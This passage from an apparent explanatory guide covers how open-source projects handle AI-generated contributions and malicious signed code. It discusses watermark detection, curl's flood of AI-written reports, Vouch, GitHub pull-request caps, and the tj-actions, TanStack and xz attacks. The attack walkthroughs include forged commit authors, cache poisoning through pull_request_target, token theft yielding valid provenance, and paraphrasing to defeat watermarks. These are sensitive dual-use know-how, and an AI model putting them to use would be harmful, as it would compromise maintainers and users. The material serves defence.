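1. It takes the 10 to 12 letters that most often begin names in human-written Python code.
2. A secret key determines which of these go on a "green list". The same key always gives the same list.
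3. The instructions to the language model ask it to start names and comments with green letters where possible.
4. A program tests whether the code works and whether the pattern is strong enough. If not, the model gets feedback and tries again, usually about twice in all.

Anyone with the key can then count how many names begin with a green letter. If 55% of names in ordinary code do so by chance, an ordinary file with 20 names will have 14 or more green ones about 13% of the time, so finding 14 proves little. The chance of 18 or more is about 1 in 1,100, so a file with 18 almost certainly has the watermark.

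Experiments with this watermarking method used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on two collections of short Python exercises. When set to flag at most 1% of ordinary code, the detector found between 64% and 97% of the watermarked programs, depending on the model and the collection. Between 89% and 97% of the watermarked programs passed their tests.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, and if every agent used such a watermark, a check of the same 1,000 commits would catch 38 to 57 of the 59 by agents and wrongly flag about 9 of the 941 by people. At least 80% of the flags would be right. But the exercises were short programs written from scratch. Dana's fix changes existing code and may introduce no new names for the check to count.

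Editing weakens the pattern. On one of the two collections, the ROC AUC fell from 0.983 to 0.946 after the researchers removed comments, and to 0.714 after they used a single instruction to have another AI model paraphrase the code and rename variables where necessary. Fahad and colleagues argue that heavy rewriting takes substantial effort and may introduce errors, but this argument is weaker now that coding agents can do the rewriting and run the tests afterwards.

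The greater difficulty is that someone has to add the watermark. PromptMark does not require access to a model's internals, so any company that builds a tool on a model could add it. But a contributor who wants to hide AI use can choose a tool without it or run a model on their own computer.

The maintainer also needs the key, or has to ask its holder to run the check. If the holder published the key, contributors could avoid the green letters, and a malicious contributor could plant them in somebody else's code. Fahad and colleagues suggest a separate key for each model, so that the watermark also shows which model wrote the code. A maintainer who checked a commit against 20 keys, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

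### What reviewers do when they think AI wrote the code

A wrong flag would do little harm if reviewers ignored it, but many say they wouldn't. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 developers in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they would start with less trust in the AI's. The rest of their answers suggest a stricter review:

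| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if a part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| They want a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |

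Developers who believe that AI wrote a change want more than a label saying so. They also want a person who can explain the change and will maintain it. Missing tests and unclear purpose were about equally common reasons to stop reviewing a change, whether or not developers believed AI wrote it.

The answers are self-reported, and the question about human-written code always came first, on the same page, which may have exaggerated the contrast. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does: 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. But this survey also always asked about AI code second, and it worded that question differently, so the gap is an upper limit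 on the effect of authorship.

Reviewers' observed behavior differs less between AI-generated and human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code. Differences in the code itself may account for some of the increase.

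Experiments can separate the effect of an authorship label from the quality of the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four security flaws and asked them to pick the better one. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, although AI models had written both, and let them change their minds. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that they were biased, but most ignored the label.

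Two other experiments, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, had different results. Among 385 developers who had to accept or reject a proposed change, labeling the change as written by a human or an AI made no measurable difference. In the study of 28 developers, those who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more carefully and repaired it better. A true label may therefore help a careful reviewer, but a detector's label would be wrong two times out of three. The evidence that true labels help is also thin, and the experiments used small laboratory tasks.

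### What a detector score is good for

A maintainer can use a score to decide which commits to look at sooner, or whom to ask how a change came about. Horikawa and colleagues recommend scores only for setting these priorities, and even there the gain is modest. If a maintainer read only the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 32% of them would be by agents. Out of 1,000 commits, the maintainer would read ten and find three of the 59 by agents. Even a very high cutoff doesn't produce a short list of near-certain cases.

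A score alone doesn't justify closing a pull request, banning a contributor or publicly labeling somebody's work as AI-generated. If a project forbids AI code, the score also can't replace the contributor's declaration, because someone with a clean score may have asked the AI for short commit messages. Scores are also a poor way to count agent commits. If a detector had become worse at recognizing Copilot in spring 2026, it would have shown Copilot's activity falling even if that activity hadn't changed.

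If a project runs a detector, its maintainers should first search commits for markers and score only those without any. They should also keep the scores private and occasionally test the detector on new commits of known origin.

Many projects could do without the detector. Since three simple counts work almost as well as 32 measurements, a maintainer can see most of what XGBoost would detect by looking at the length of the message and the size of the change. If a project publishes a size limit, contributors can also check their changes against it before they submit. The open-tv pull request would have exceeded almost any such limit, and the maintainer could have asked for it in smaller pieces, each with an explanation, without deciding whether the contributor was telling the truth about autocompletion.

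## Handling newcomers, bug reports and other unsigned submissions

Size limits apply only to code changes, and much of what strangers send to a project contains no code. They also send issues, comments and security reports, which an AI system can write in seconds. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once, and many of the submitters couldn't answer follow-up questions.

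### Why an issue has no signature

GitHub doesn't appear to have explained why it offers no signatures for issues. The likely reason is that contributors sign commits on the computer that holds their private key, but type issues into a web form, and GitHub stores the text in a database under their account. People also edit issues afterwards, and each edit would invalidate the existing signature.

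Dana can still sign a report by hand and attach the signature:

```
ssh-keygen -Y sign -n report -f ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 report.md
```

The maintainer checks it against the project's list of keys:

```
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I dana@example.org \
  -n report -s report.md.sig < report.md
```

The word "report" keeps this signature separate from commit signatures, which use "git". Dana's line in the list has to permit both, with `namespaces="git,report"`.

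A valid signature would show that the report was signed with the same key as Dana's earlier work, and the maintainer could still check it if the project moved to another host. That helps with the few reporters a project already knows. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes on his blog that most reports to curl come from first-time reporters, often under pseudonyms. He doesn't mind this, and he doesn't much care whether an AI found the problem. The curl team wants to know whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, which a signature can't show.

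### What happened to curl's security reports

From April 2019, curl paid rewards for security reports through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, and the false reports could take a long time to disprove. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

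Stenberg suspected that paying for reports was a big part of the problem. His evidence is mixed, because HackerOne's figures showed reports to curl rising sharply while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, stayed flat or fell slightly. He admits that he can still only speculate about why curl suffered more. He rejected the popular suggestion of charging a small fee to report, because it would mean handling international payments and disputes and would keep out some people with genuine findings.

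At the same time, curl moved its reports to GitHub. According to Stenberg's blog, GitHub emailed the full text of each report, which could leak a flaw, and offered no labels for marking AI slop and no way to publish rejected reports. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards.

By April, when Stenberg declared the slop over, the team was again confirming 15–16% of reports, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the rewards may have helped, but better AI tools probably mattered more. When he asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, and those projects can't all have stopped paying rewards that winter.

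Good reports turned out to be more work than bad ones. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About 15 of every 100 reports in 2024 were real. In the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2024, the project would receive 400 to 500 in 2026. The team would have to fix the problems described in the 60 to 80 real ones as well as reject the rest.

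So the curl team took a holiday and accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 until the morning of August 3, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He ignored the one report that someone emailed anyway. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the pause possibly the "best project decision in a long while". He had feared a flood of reports on reopening, but his weekly email of August 8 mentions only seven that week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

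A pause also delays serious reports. In September an Anthropic researcher, using the company's scanning tool, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's computer. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, but he calls the flaw one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. If the report had arrived on July 1, it would have waited a month.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues, so that anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of past submissions fell below "high". The policy gives attackers a little more time to exploit these flaws, but Stenberg accepts that because the maintainers were close to their limit.

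In November, after asking for a scan by the same Anthropic tool, the curl team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. It confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw the report warned about. The tool had found 41 real problems but mislabelled most of them, and people had to sort them.

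According to Stenberg's blog, curl received hundreds of reports in recent months, and every one involved AI to some extent. Ignoring anything made with AI, as maintainers are sometimes told to do, would have excluded nearly all of them, including the one about the September flaw.

### Vouching for accounts

curl can judge a report by the flaw it describes. A project that gets many pull requests may want to know something about the sender before anyone reads the code, without asking for a key. Hashimoto, of Ghostty, published a tool for this in February 2026, called Vouch. It keeps a plain-text list of accounts that may contribute:

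```
# Accounts a maintainer has vouched for or denounced
github:dana-okafor
-github:example-spammer Submitted AI slop
```

A minus sign marks an account that the project has denounced, optionally with a reason. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) reproduces the tool's instructions, which Dana's case would follow like this:

1. Dana opens a pull request. An automated job looks for Dana's account on the list, doesn't find it, and closes the request.
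2. Dana opens an issue, with a short introduction and a description of the planned contribution.
3. A maintainer replies `vouch`. Another job adds Dana's account to the list and commits the change.
4. Dana reopens the pull request. The job checks the list again and leaves the request open.
5. If Dana later abuses this, a maintainer can comment `denounce @dana-okafor` with a reason, and the job changes the entry.

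Projects don't have to close submissions that fail the check, and they can also apply the check to issues. A project that checks issues has to give newcomers another place to introduce themselves, such as GitHub's discussion pages.

Hashimoto doesn't want the introduction to be hard. *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (It's FOSS) quotes the tool's FAQ, which describes the main target as "low-effort drive-by contributions". An agent can write an introduction too, but its operator has to wait for a person to read it at every project they want to enter. The wait is a minor nuisance for somebody who wants to fix a bug in one project but a serious one for somebody sending patches to hundreds.

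Ghostty uses Vouch, though Hashimoto labels it experimental and has published no figures on its effect. Tangled, another code host, has its own vouching system.

Vouch's instructions call shared lists a "web of trust", but this web differs a good deal from the kernel's. The kernel's web links keys to people who have usually met. Vouch lists account names, so it gives no evidence of who Dana is, and anyone who takes over Dana's account also gets Dana's place on the list. Someone else can also get that place if Dana renames the account, because GitHub lets others register the old name. The chain is also shorter than the kernel's, because by default only collaborators with a suitable role can add people, and listed contributors can't.

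The chain gets longer when projects share lists. A project can set Vouch to accept everyone another project has vouched for and block everyone it has denounced. Dana then needs only one introduction, but the second project also inherits the first one's mistakes, and somebody denounced after a quarrel may be locked out of projects they have never contacted. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a site, built by a developer called rosslazer, that collects the lists from across GitHub and scores each account. Vouches from projects with many stars count for more, although a star shows only that somebody liked the software, not that its maintainers vouch carefully.

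Some projects may prefer a more lenient setting that blocks only denounced accounts. It adds no work for newcomers, but a spammer can evade it by opening a new account.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

Vouch closes a pull request after it is opened, when GitHub has already notified people. By February 2026, maintainers could use GitHub's own settings to prevent this by limiting pull requests to collaborators or turning them off, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. Both settings block all outside contributors, including Dana.

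In June, GitHub (2026) added a less drastic option, a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close a request or get one merged before opening another. Since August, one setting can cover all of an organization's repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

| Setting | Who can still open a pull request |
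|---|---|
| Pull requests off | Nobody |
| Collaborators only | People the project has already let in |
| Cap on open requests | Everybody, up to the cap |
| Cap with a bypass list | Everybody up to the cap, and listed people without limit |

In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told fellow developers of GRASS, a program for mapping and geographic data, that the cap on open pull requests per user can be any number from 1 to 1,000. Choinière left the bypass list empty to limit the damage if someone hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

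GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* contains no measurement of the noise. Its main figure is the growth in merged pull requests across the site, from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million in 2026. That growth explains why GitHub built the feature but doesn't show that it works. For evidence that it works, the post relies on comments from maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents, said the feature had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, liked that outsiders could still contribute. Both are satisfied users whom GitHub chose to quote, so their praise is weak evidence.

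As a rough guess from older data, a cap of three open pull requests would have stopped nine of the 12 that one account sent to DataFusion, if none had been closed in the meantime. The cap counts only open requests, so closing one makes room for another. If maintainers close slop after six hours, the typical time in the study by Raskin and colleagues, an account with a cap of one could still send four a day. Like a limit per person, a cap would also do nothing about accounts that submit slop only once.

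Pull requests that an AI agent opens for Dana count toward Dana's cap, but drafts don't. A cap in one project doesn't stop somebody from sending one patch to each of 300 projects. GitHub wrote in June that it was exploring controls for that case and developing a similar cap for issues.

### Archestra's gate

Archestra, a company that makes an open-source AI platform, wanted to stop comments and issues as well. Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*, reports that the company offered $900 for a feature and AI accounts helped push the discussion to 253 comments, many of them empty "implementation plans". Another requested feature drew 27 pull requests, and most of the submitters hadn't tried testing the code. One employee spent half a day every week cleaning up.

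Archestra first wrote a bot that scored contributors by their merged pull requests and a few other signals. The scores helped the team tell contributors apart but didn't stop the spam. A second bot closed suspected slop, along with some legitimate pull requests. In April 2026 the company closed the repository to anyone who hadn't registered on its website.

GitHub has no setting for such a list, so Archestra improvised. GitHub can restrict comments, issues and pull requests to "prior contributors", which it defines as accounts named as the author of a commit on the main branch. When somebody accepts Archestra's rules on the website and solves a puzzle meant for humans, an automated job adds their name to a file and commits the change with that person as the author:

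```
git commit --author="dana-okafor <ID+dana-okafor@users.noreply.github.com>" \
  -m "chore: add dana-okafor to external contributors"
```

GitHub now treats Dana as a contributor, although Dana has never changed a line. The gate works because GitHub accepts the author field without verifying it, the same weakness that let Holtgrave's team imitate Dependabot.

A project that copies Archestra's gate should also require a maintainer's approval before automated jobs run on any outsider's code. Many projects require this approval only for first-time contributors, and a person who has passed the gate no longer counts as one.

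Iskhakov calls the gate a "nuclear option" and hasn't published figures on what happened to the spam afterwards.

### What honest newcomers pay

Archestra's gate blocked some honest people. In May, a developer who wanted to work on three paid issues wrote in Archestra's community chat (2026) that GitHub had refused their comments, and asked for access. A week later, another developer had a fix ready and offered to show it before asking for access. A community member suggested posting a link to the code and keeping the message short, because long and well-structured messages get "read as slop regardless of your effort in the matter".

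That advice is probably right, unfortunately. Newcomers used to show good faith by writing a careful explanation, but reviewers have learned to distrust these because agents write them so easily. Newcomers who write in a second language and use AI to polish their English are likely to suffer most.

GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors, so it made its controls optional. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these contributors give up. Maintainers see the slop that a restriction blocks, but they don't hear from people who read the instructions and decide not to submit their fix.

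For a small project, a cap of two or three open requests per account is the best place to start, because it doesn't affect somebody with one fix. Vouching makes sense if most of the slop comes from accounts that submit only once, which a cap can't stop. A gate like Archestra's is hard to justify unless the spam has spread to the discussions and driven contributors away. Archestra also offered cash for resolving its issues, which probably attracted much of the spam, and a project doing the same could stop offering money before adding a gate.

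### Checking the work instead of the sender

A maintainer can avoid judging strangers by requiring evidence about their code instead. According to Stenberg, pull requests have been much less trouble for curl than security reports, because nobody needs to look at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. The same checks apply to Dana, an agent and a maintainer.

AutoGPT has built its whole process around this idea, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. Contributors' agents ignored the project's guidelines until Tindle's team moved them into files that agents load automatically, next to the code. The team then set these conditions:

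- A pull request must follow the project's template and include a test plan. The wording of the template also prompts an agent to start the program and try the change.
- Tests must cover 80% of the backend code, or GitHub blocks the merge.
- The contributor must accept a licence agreement in a browser, while logged in to GitHub. The project closes the request if this hasn't happened within a week.
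- Before marking a reviewer's comment as resolved, the contributor must link the commit that fixed the problem.

The licence step is meant to involve a human, since few people let an agent use a browser logged in to their account. It will stop working if that becomes common. Tindle also takes departures from the template as a sign of a human contributor, because agents follow it exactly. He is therefore kinder to people who don't.

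Nearly all pull requests to AutoGPT now work, but they don't always fit the project's plans, and somebody has to read them to find out whether they do.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests for each one. The maintainers would not have merged many of the fixes that passed the tests. In a smaller check of fixes for 27 issues, the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix for only one issue. Maintainers therefore have good reason to close a pull request unread if it fails a sound test, but one that passes still needs review.

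The reasons that Raskin and colleagues collected suggest that much of the reading would remain. Of the 1,161 stated reasons, 207 (18%) concerned duplicates, missing tests or wrong fixes, which a script has some chance of detecting. Another 18% concerned changes that were pointless or made no sense, and a pointless change can pass every test.

A bug report's equivalent of a test is a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for one, along with the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. The report should open with a few human-written sentences explaining what is wrong and what harm it does. Someone who can't write those sentences hasn't understood the flaw well enough to report it. AI tools have made reproducers easy to create, so most good reports now include one. A reproducer shows that the program misbehaves, but not that anyone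 would ever run into the problem, so curl's team still had to judge each of the 45 findings by hand.

### Checking reports before they arrive

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried shifting that judgment away from the maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft AI model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project.

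By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At half an hour each, reading 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports.

All six projects already received support from a GitHub security fund, and few other projects can expect seven researchers to check their reports. The remaining 44 flaws also show that checking reports isn't enough to clear the backlog. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

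## When a validly signed contribution is malicious

A project checks a contributor's identity once, adds the key or account to a list, and from then on trusts whatever arrives under that name. Some attackers have exploited this by putting a trusted name on a commit without having the matching key. Others have stolen the credentials of a person or bot that the project trusts. At least one attacker spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust in order to abuse it.

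### Impersonating a bot

In March 2025 an attacker added malicious code to `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated jobs. The code printed the jobs' passwords and access tokens into their logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes how the attacker stole an access token with write access to the repository from the project's own bot. The attacker then made the malicious commit look like the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and moved the project's version tags to it. Every job that referenced a version by its tag then ran the malicious code.

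The stolen token came from reviewdog, another project that made a component tj-actions used. Reviewdog automatically invited past contributors to join and gave them write access, and its maintainer later agreed that the attacker may have got in this way.

Renovate signs its commits, but this one had no signature. In the online discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, Renovate's maintainer recalled that GitHub had labeled the commit "Unverified" and said most people don't look at the label. Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* treats the missing signature as evidence that nobody had broken into the Renovate account. The attack came to light because a StepSecurity monitoring tool detected a connection to an unexpected network address.

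A signing rule might not have stopped the commit. According to Unit 42, the attacker added it to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the project's settings merged automatically. A signing rule on the main branch would have blocked that merge. But Renovate's maintainer, writing from memory, said the commit wasn't on any branch. This is possible because GitHub lets people reach a commit in a fork through the original repository, so a tag can point to code that never passed through the main branch. A project that publishes components should therefore also use a ruleset to stop people from moving existing tags.

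A more careful attacker could still have satisfied a signing rule by naming Renovate as the author and signing as the committer from their own account.

A similar attack hit Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, in March 2026. The attacker took over a service account and moved 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub component to new commits. According to Socket, each new commit copied the details of the one it replaced, so the history looked normal. GitHub had signed the originals when maintainers merged them on its website. The attacker couldn't reproduce GitHub's signatures, so the new commits were unsigned. A script that compared each tag's signature with the previous day's would have flagged all 75.

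### Publishing from stolen accounts

The attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, publish from real accounts, so they don't need to imitate anyone. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern. Attackers trick the maintainer of a popular package into giving up a password, or exploit a weakness in the project's release process. They then publish a malicious version that runs a script on the computer of anyone who installs it. The script collects publishing keys, GitHub tokens, SSH keys and other secrets, which the worm uses to infect the victim's own packages.

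In its early waves, the worm stole access tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and published under the victims' names, according to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*. In August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop spread through the GitHub accounts of several popular libraries. The number of affected packages is unclear, because *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave very different counts on the same day. In September, a version of the worm that researchers had already documented turned up in four more npm releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

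A signing rule on a Git branch can't stop any of this because the malicious versions go straight to the registry. The worm also threatens commit signing because it steals SSH keys, which many contributors sign with. If Dana's key has no passphrase, the attacker can sign commits as Dana from anywhere. Storing the key on a hardware device avoids this.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Provenance should make stolen publishing tokens less useful, because users can check that a package came from the project's own build system. TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries, had set up provenance and stored no npm token to steal. Attackers nevertheless published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on May 11, 2026, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Rapid7 published the vulnerability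 record, and traeai's *Postmortem* summarizes TanStack's own account of the attack.

1. The attacker opened a pull request. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran code from it with the project's own permissions, through a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`.
2. That code put malicious files into a cache that the release job also used.
3. When the release job next ran, it loaded the files from the cache, and the attacker's code started running inside it.
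4. The code searched the computer's memory for the short-lived token with which the job proves its identity to other services.
5. It used this token to publish to npm as TanStack. It also got a signing certificate from Sigstore, the service that gitsign uses.

Each malicious version therefore had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, according to VentureBeat. Level 3 is supposed to mean that one build can't influence another and that the build's own steps can't reach the signing secrets. The attacker broke both conditions. The provenance still correctly showed that TanStack's release job had produced the packages, so users who checked it had no reason to be suspicious.

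The attack did not require anyone to merge the pull request, so it bypassed the signing rules, reviews and lists of trusted keys that protect the main branch. The best defence would have been to keep strangers' code out of any job that has the project's permissions or shares a cache with the release job.

An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. By then the packages were spreading, and the campaign reached 172 packages within 48 hours. Others have since copied the method. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, describes a version from October that also spreads with valid Sigstore attestations.

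### The xz backdoor

The attacker behind the xz backdoor was given access by the project's maintainer and did not need to steal it. Most Linux systems include xz, a compression program and library that Lasse Collin had maintained for years without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a contributor using the name Jia Tan took over the project.

| Date | What happened |
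|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | People with otherwise unknown email addresses complain about slow progress and press Collin to give up control |
| June 2022 | Collin, who has mentioned long-term mental health problems, calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor in the repository's test files and releases version 5.6.0 |
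| March 2024 | Jia Tan releases 5.6.1, with the backdoor improved |

Most of the backdoor's code was in Git, disguised as compressed test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download to build their packages. On some distributions, including Debian and Fedora, the SSH server loads the xz library indirectly, so the attacker could run any command there without logging in.

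Jia Tan signed both archives. Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. After the news broke, Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the same key had apparently signed older releases. The signature couldn't show whether the attacker had prepared for a long time or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought theft less likely, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

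The commits themselves had no signatures, but requiring them would have changed nothing, since Jia Tan would have signed. Automated releases with provenance might have made the xz attack harder. If a build system had made the archives directly from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the activating script in Git, where other people could see it. In TanStack's case, however, provenance falsely reassured users.

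Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because SSH logins on Debian test systems had become slow. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. When he published his findings on March 29, version 5.6.0 had been out for 34 days and was mostly in pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

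### What signatures stop, trace and miss

The cases differ in what the attacker controlled, and that largely determines what a signature check could have done.

| Case | Kind of attack | What a signature check would show | What signatures are good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions and Trivy | Impersonation, after stealing a token or account | The commits lack the signature that the real ones have | Stopping a careless attacker, if the check covers tags |
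| Shai-Hulud, early waves | Stolen credentials | The package comes from its usual publisher | Little, since the registry accepts the stolen token |
| TanStack | Stolen credentials, taken from a running job | A valid certificate and valid provenance | Tracing which job published what, and when |
| xz | Betrayed trust | A valid signature from a maintainer | Tracing which releases to examine |

The first row supports Holtgrave and colleagues' advice that widely used projects should consider enforcing signatures. In the other cases, a stricter signing rule would not have affected the attack itself. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would have been a better obstacle, although Collin reviewed much of Jia Tan's work and missed the backdoor.

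### Revoking the key

Suppose Dana has become a trusted contributor, and the maintainer learns that Dana's laptop is infected with Shai-Hulud. Revoking Dana's keys and tokens first can make things worse. VentureBeat and Cross both warn that some versions of the worm install a program that deletes the user's whole home directory when somebody revokes a stolen GitHub token. Dana should isolate the laptop first, then immediately revoke the tokens from another computer.

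How to revoke the signing key depends on its type:

- **PGP.** Dana publishes a revocation made with the Certify key, and everyone else has to download it. Git then marks commits signed with that key with the letter `R`.
- **SSH.** The maintainer deletes Dana's line from the list of allowed signers on the main branch. The script from the section on requiring signatures will then reject new pull requests signed with the key.
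- **Gitsign.** There is no lasting key to revoke. Dana has to secure the login, and the project should stop accepting that email address until then.

Every other credential on the laptop needs replacing too. Aqua Security was breached 20 days before the attack on Trivy's tags. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), it is highly likely that the attacker used a token from that breach that nobody had replaced. Some victims also use malicious versions of their own packages internally, which could reinfect a rebuilt system, according to IntelFusions. They need to rebuild from sources they know are clean.

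### Reviewing what the key signed

To find Dana's signed commits, the maintainer can search for the fingerprint of the key:

```
git log --all --format='%GF %h %cs %s' | grep '^SHA256:Xk3v'
```

This search lists the commits on every branch and tag in the maintainer's copy. It misses release archives, emailed patches, work in other projects and anything Dana didn't sign. It would have found little in xz, where the commits were unsigned and the decisive script wasn't in Git.

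Collin, who posts as Larhzu, had to review the changes from December 2022 to March 2024 by hand. He published the review and clean releases two months after the backdoor was discovered. The review is on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes xz. Most of Jia Tan's work was fine. Besides the backdoor, Collin found a stray full stop in a build file, which had silently disabled a security feature. He also checked the older archives signed by Jia Tan against the repository and found no malicious content.

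He could do this partly because he remembered who had written what. One commit had attracted suspicion because of its time zone, but he explained that Jia Tan had put it in his name with his consent. Someone who took over a project after a compromise would lack that knowledge and would have to rely on the platform's records, which can be wrong or incomplete. GitHub showed Collin as having closed all of xz's pull requests on April 5, 2024, although GitHub had closed them itself. According to Unit 42, GitHub's audit log doesn't record changes to tags for organizations on the free plan, which helped the tj-actions attacker go unnoticed.

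Other projects that accepted the contributor's code also need to be warned. Jia Tan had contributed to libarchive, another compression library. taviso, a contributor to the security mailing list where Freund had posted, pointed out a change there that stopped filtering control characters from error messages, and libarchive's developers reverted it. The kernel developer Kees Cook asked colleagues not to accept code from Jia Tan, Collin or anyone else connected with the XZ project until they understood the backdoor. That was a sensible precaution, but it shows that an honest maintainer can also temporarily lose people's trust.

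### What earlier signatures are still worth

When a trusted person turns out to be malicious, their old signatures still show reliably which work is theirs, but they are no longer a reason to accept it. After the xz discovery, packagers drew the line in different places:

- Debian went back to 5.4.5, which Jia Tan had also signed.
- Gentoo's *xz-utils* page blocked newer releases because a "potentially compromised" maintainer had signed them, while noting that there was no evidence of malicious code in them.
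- *PSA*, a notice to users of the programming language Julia, offered 5.2.5, which contained no commits by Jia Tan. The packagers had checked it against Collin's key.

Debian's choice turned out to be safe, but nobody could know that until Collin had finished his review. Julia made the most cautious choice, which was possible because Collin had his own key. On the security mailing list, Anthony Liguori had warned that the attacker could replace older archives too. But Collin confirmed that he alone had made every archive signed with his key, so a replacement would have had the wrong signature.

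If somebody stole Dana's key, the signatures from before the theft are as good as ever. The difficulty is telling them apart from the thief's, because a thief can backdate a commit. The maintainer needs one commit ID recorded before the theft, for example from a colleague's copy of the repository that nobody has updated since. Every commit in the history behind that ID must be at least as old, since a thief who inserted one there would have changed the ID. Only Dana's later commits need a review. With `a71e08` as the recorded ID, this lists them:

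```
git log --format='%GF %h %s' a71e08..origin/main | grep '^SHA256:Xk3v'
```

A public signing log makes this easier for people who use gitsign. Signers don't choose the time recorded in each entry, so a thief can't backdate one. The log also lists signings under Dana's address for projects the maintainer has never heard of. But it contains digests, not code, so somebody still has to find and read whatever the thief signed. The log also protects only people who check it. The certificates in the TanStack attack came from Sigstore too, and 84 releases in six minutes should have stood out to anyone watching.

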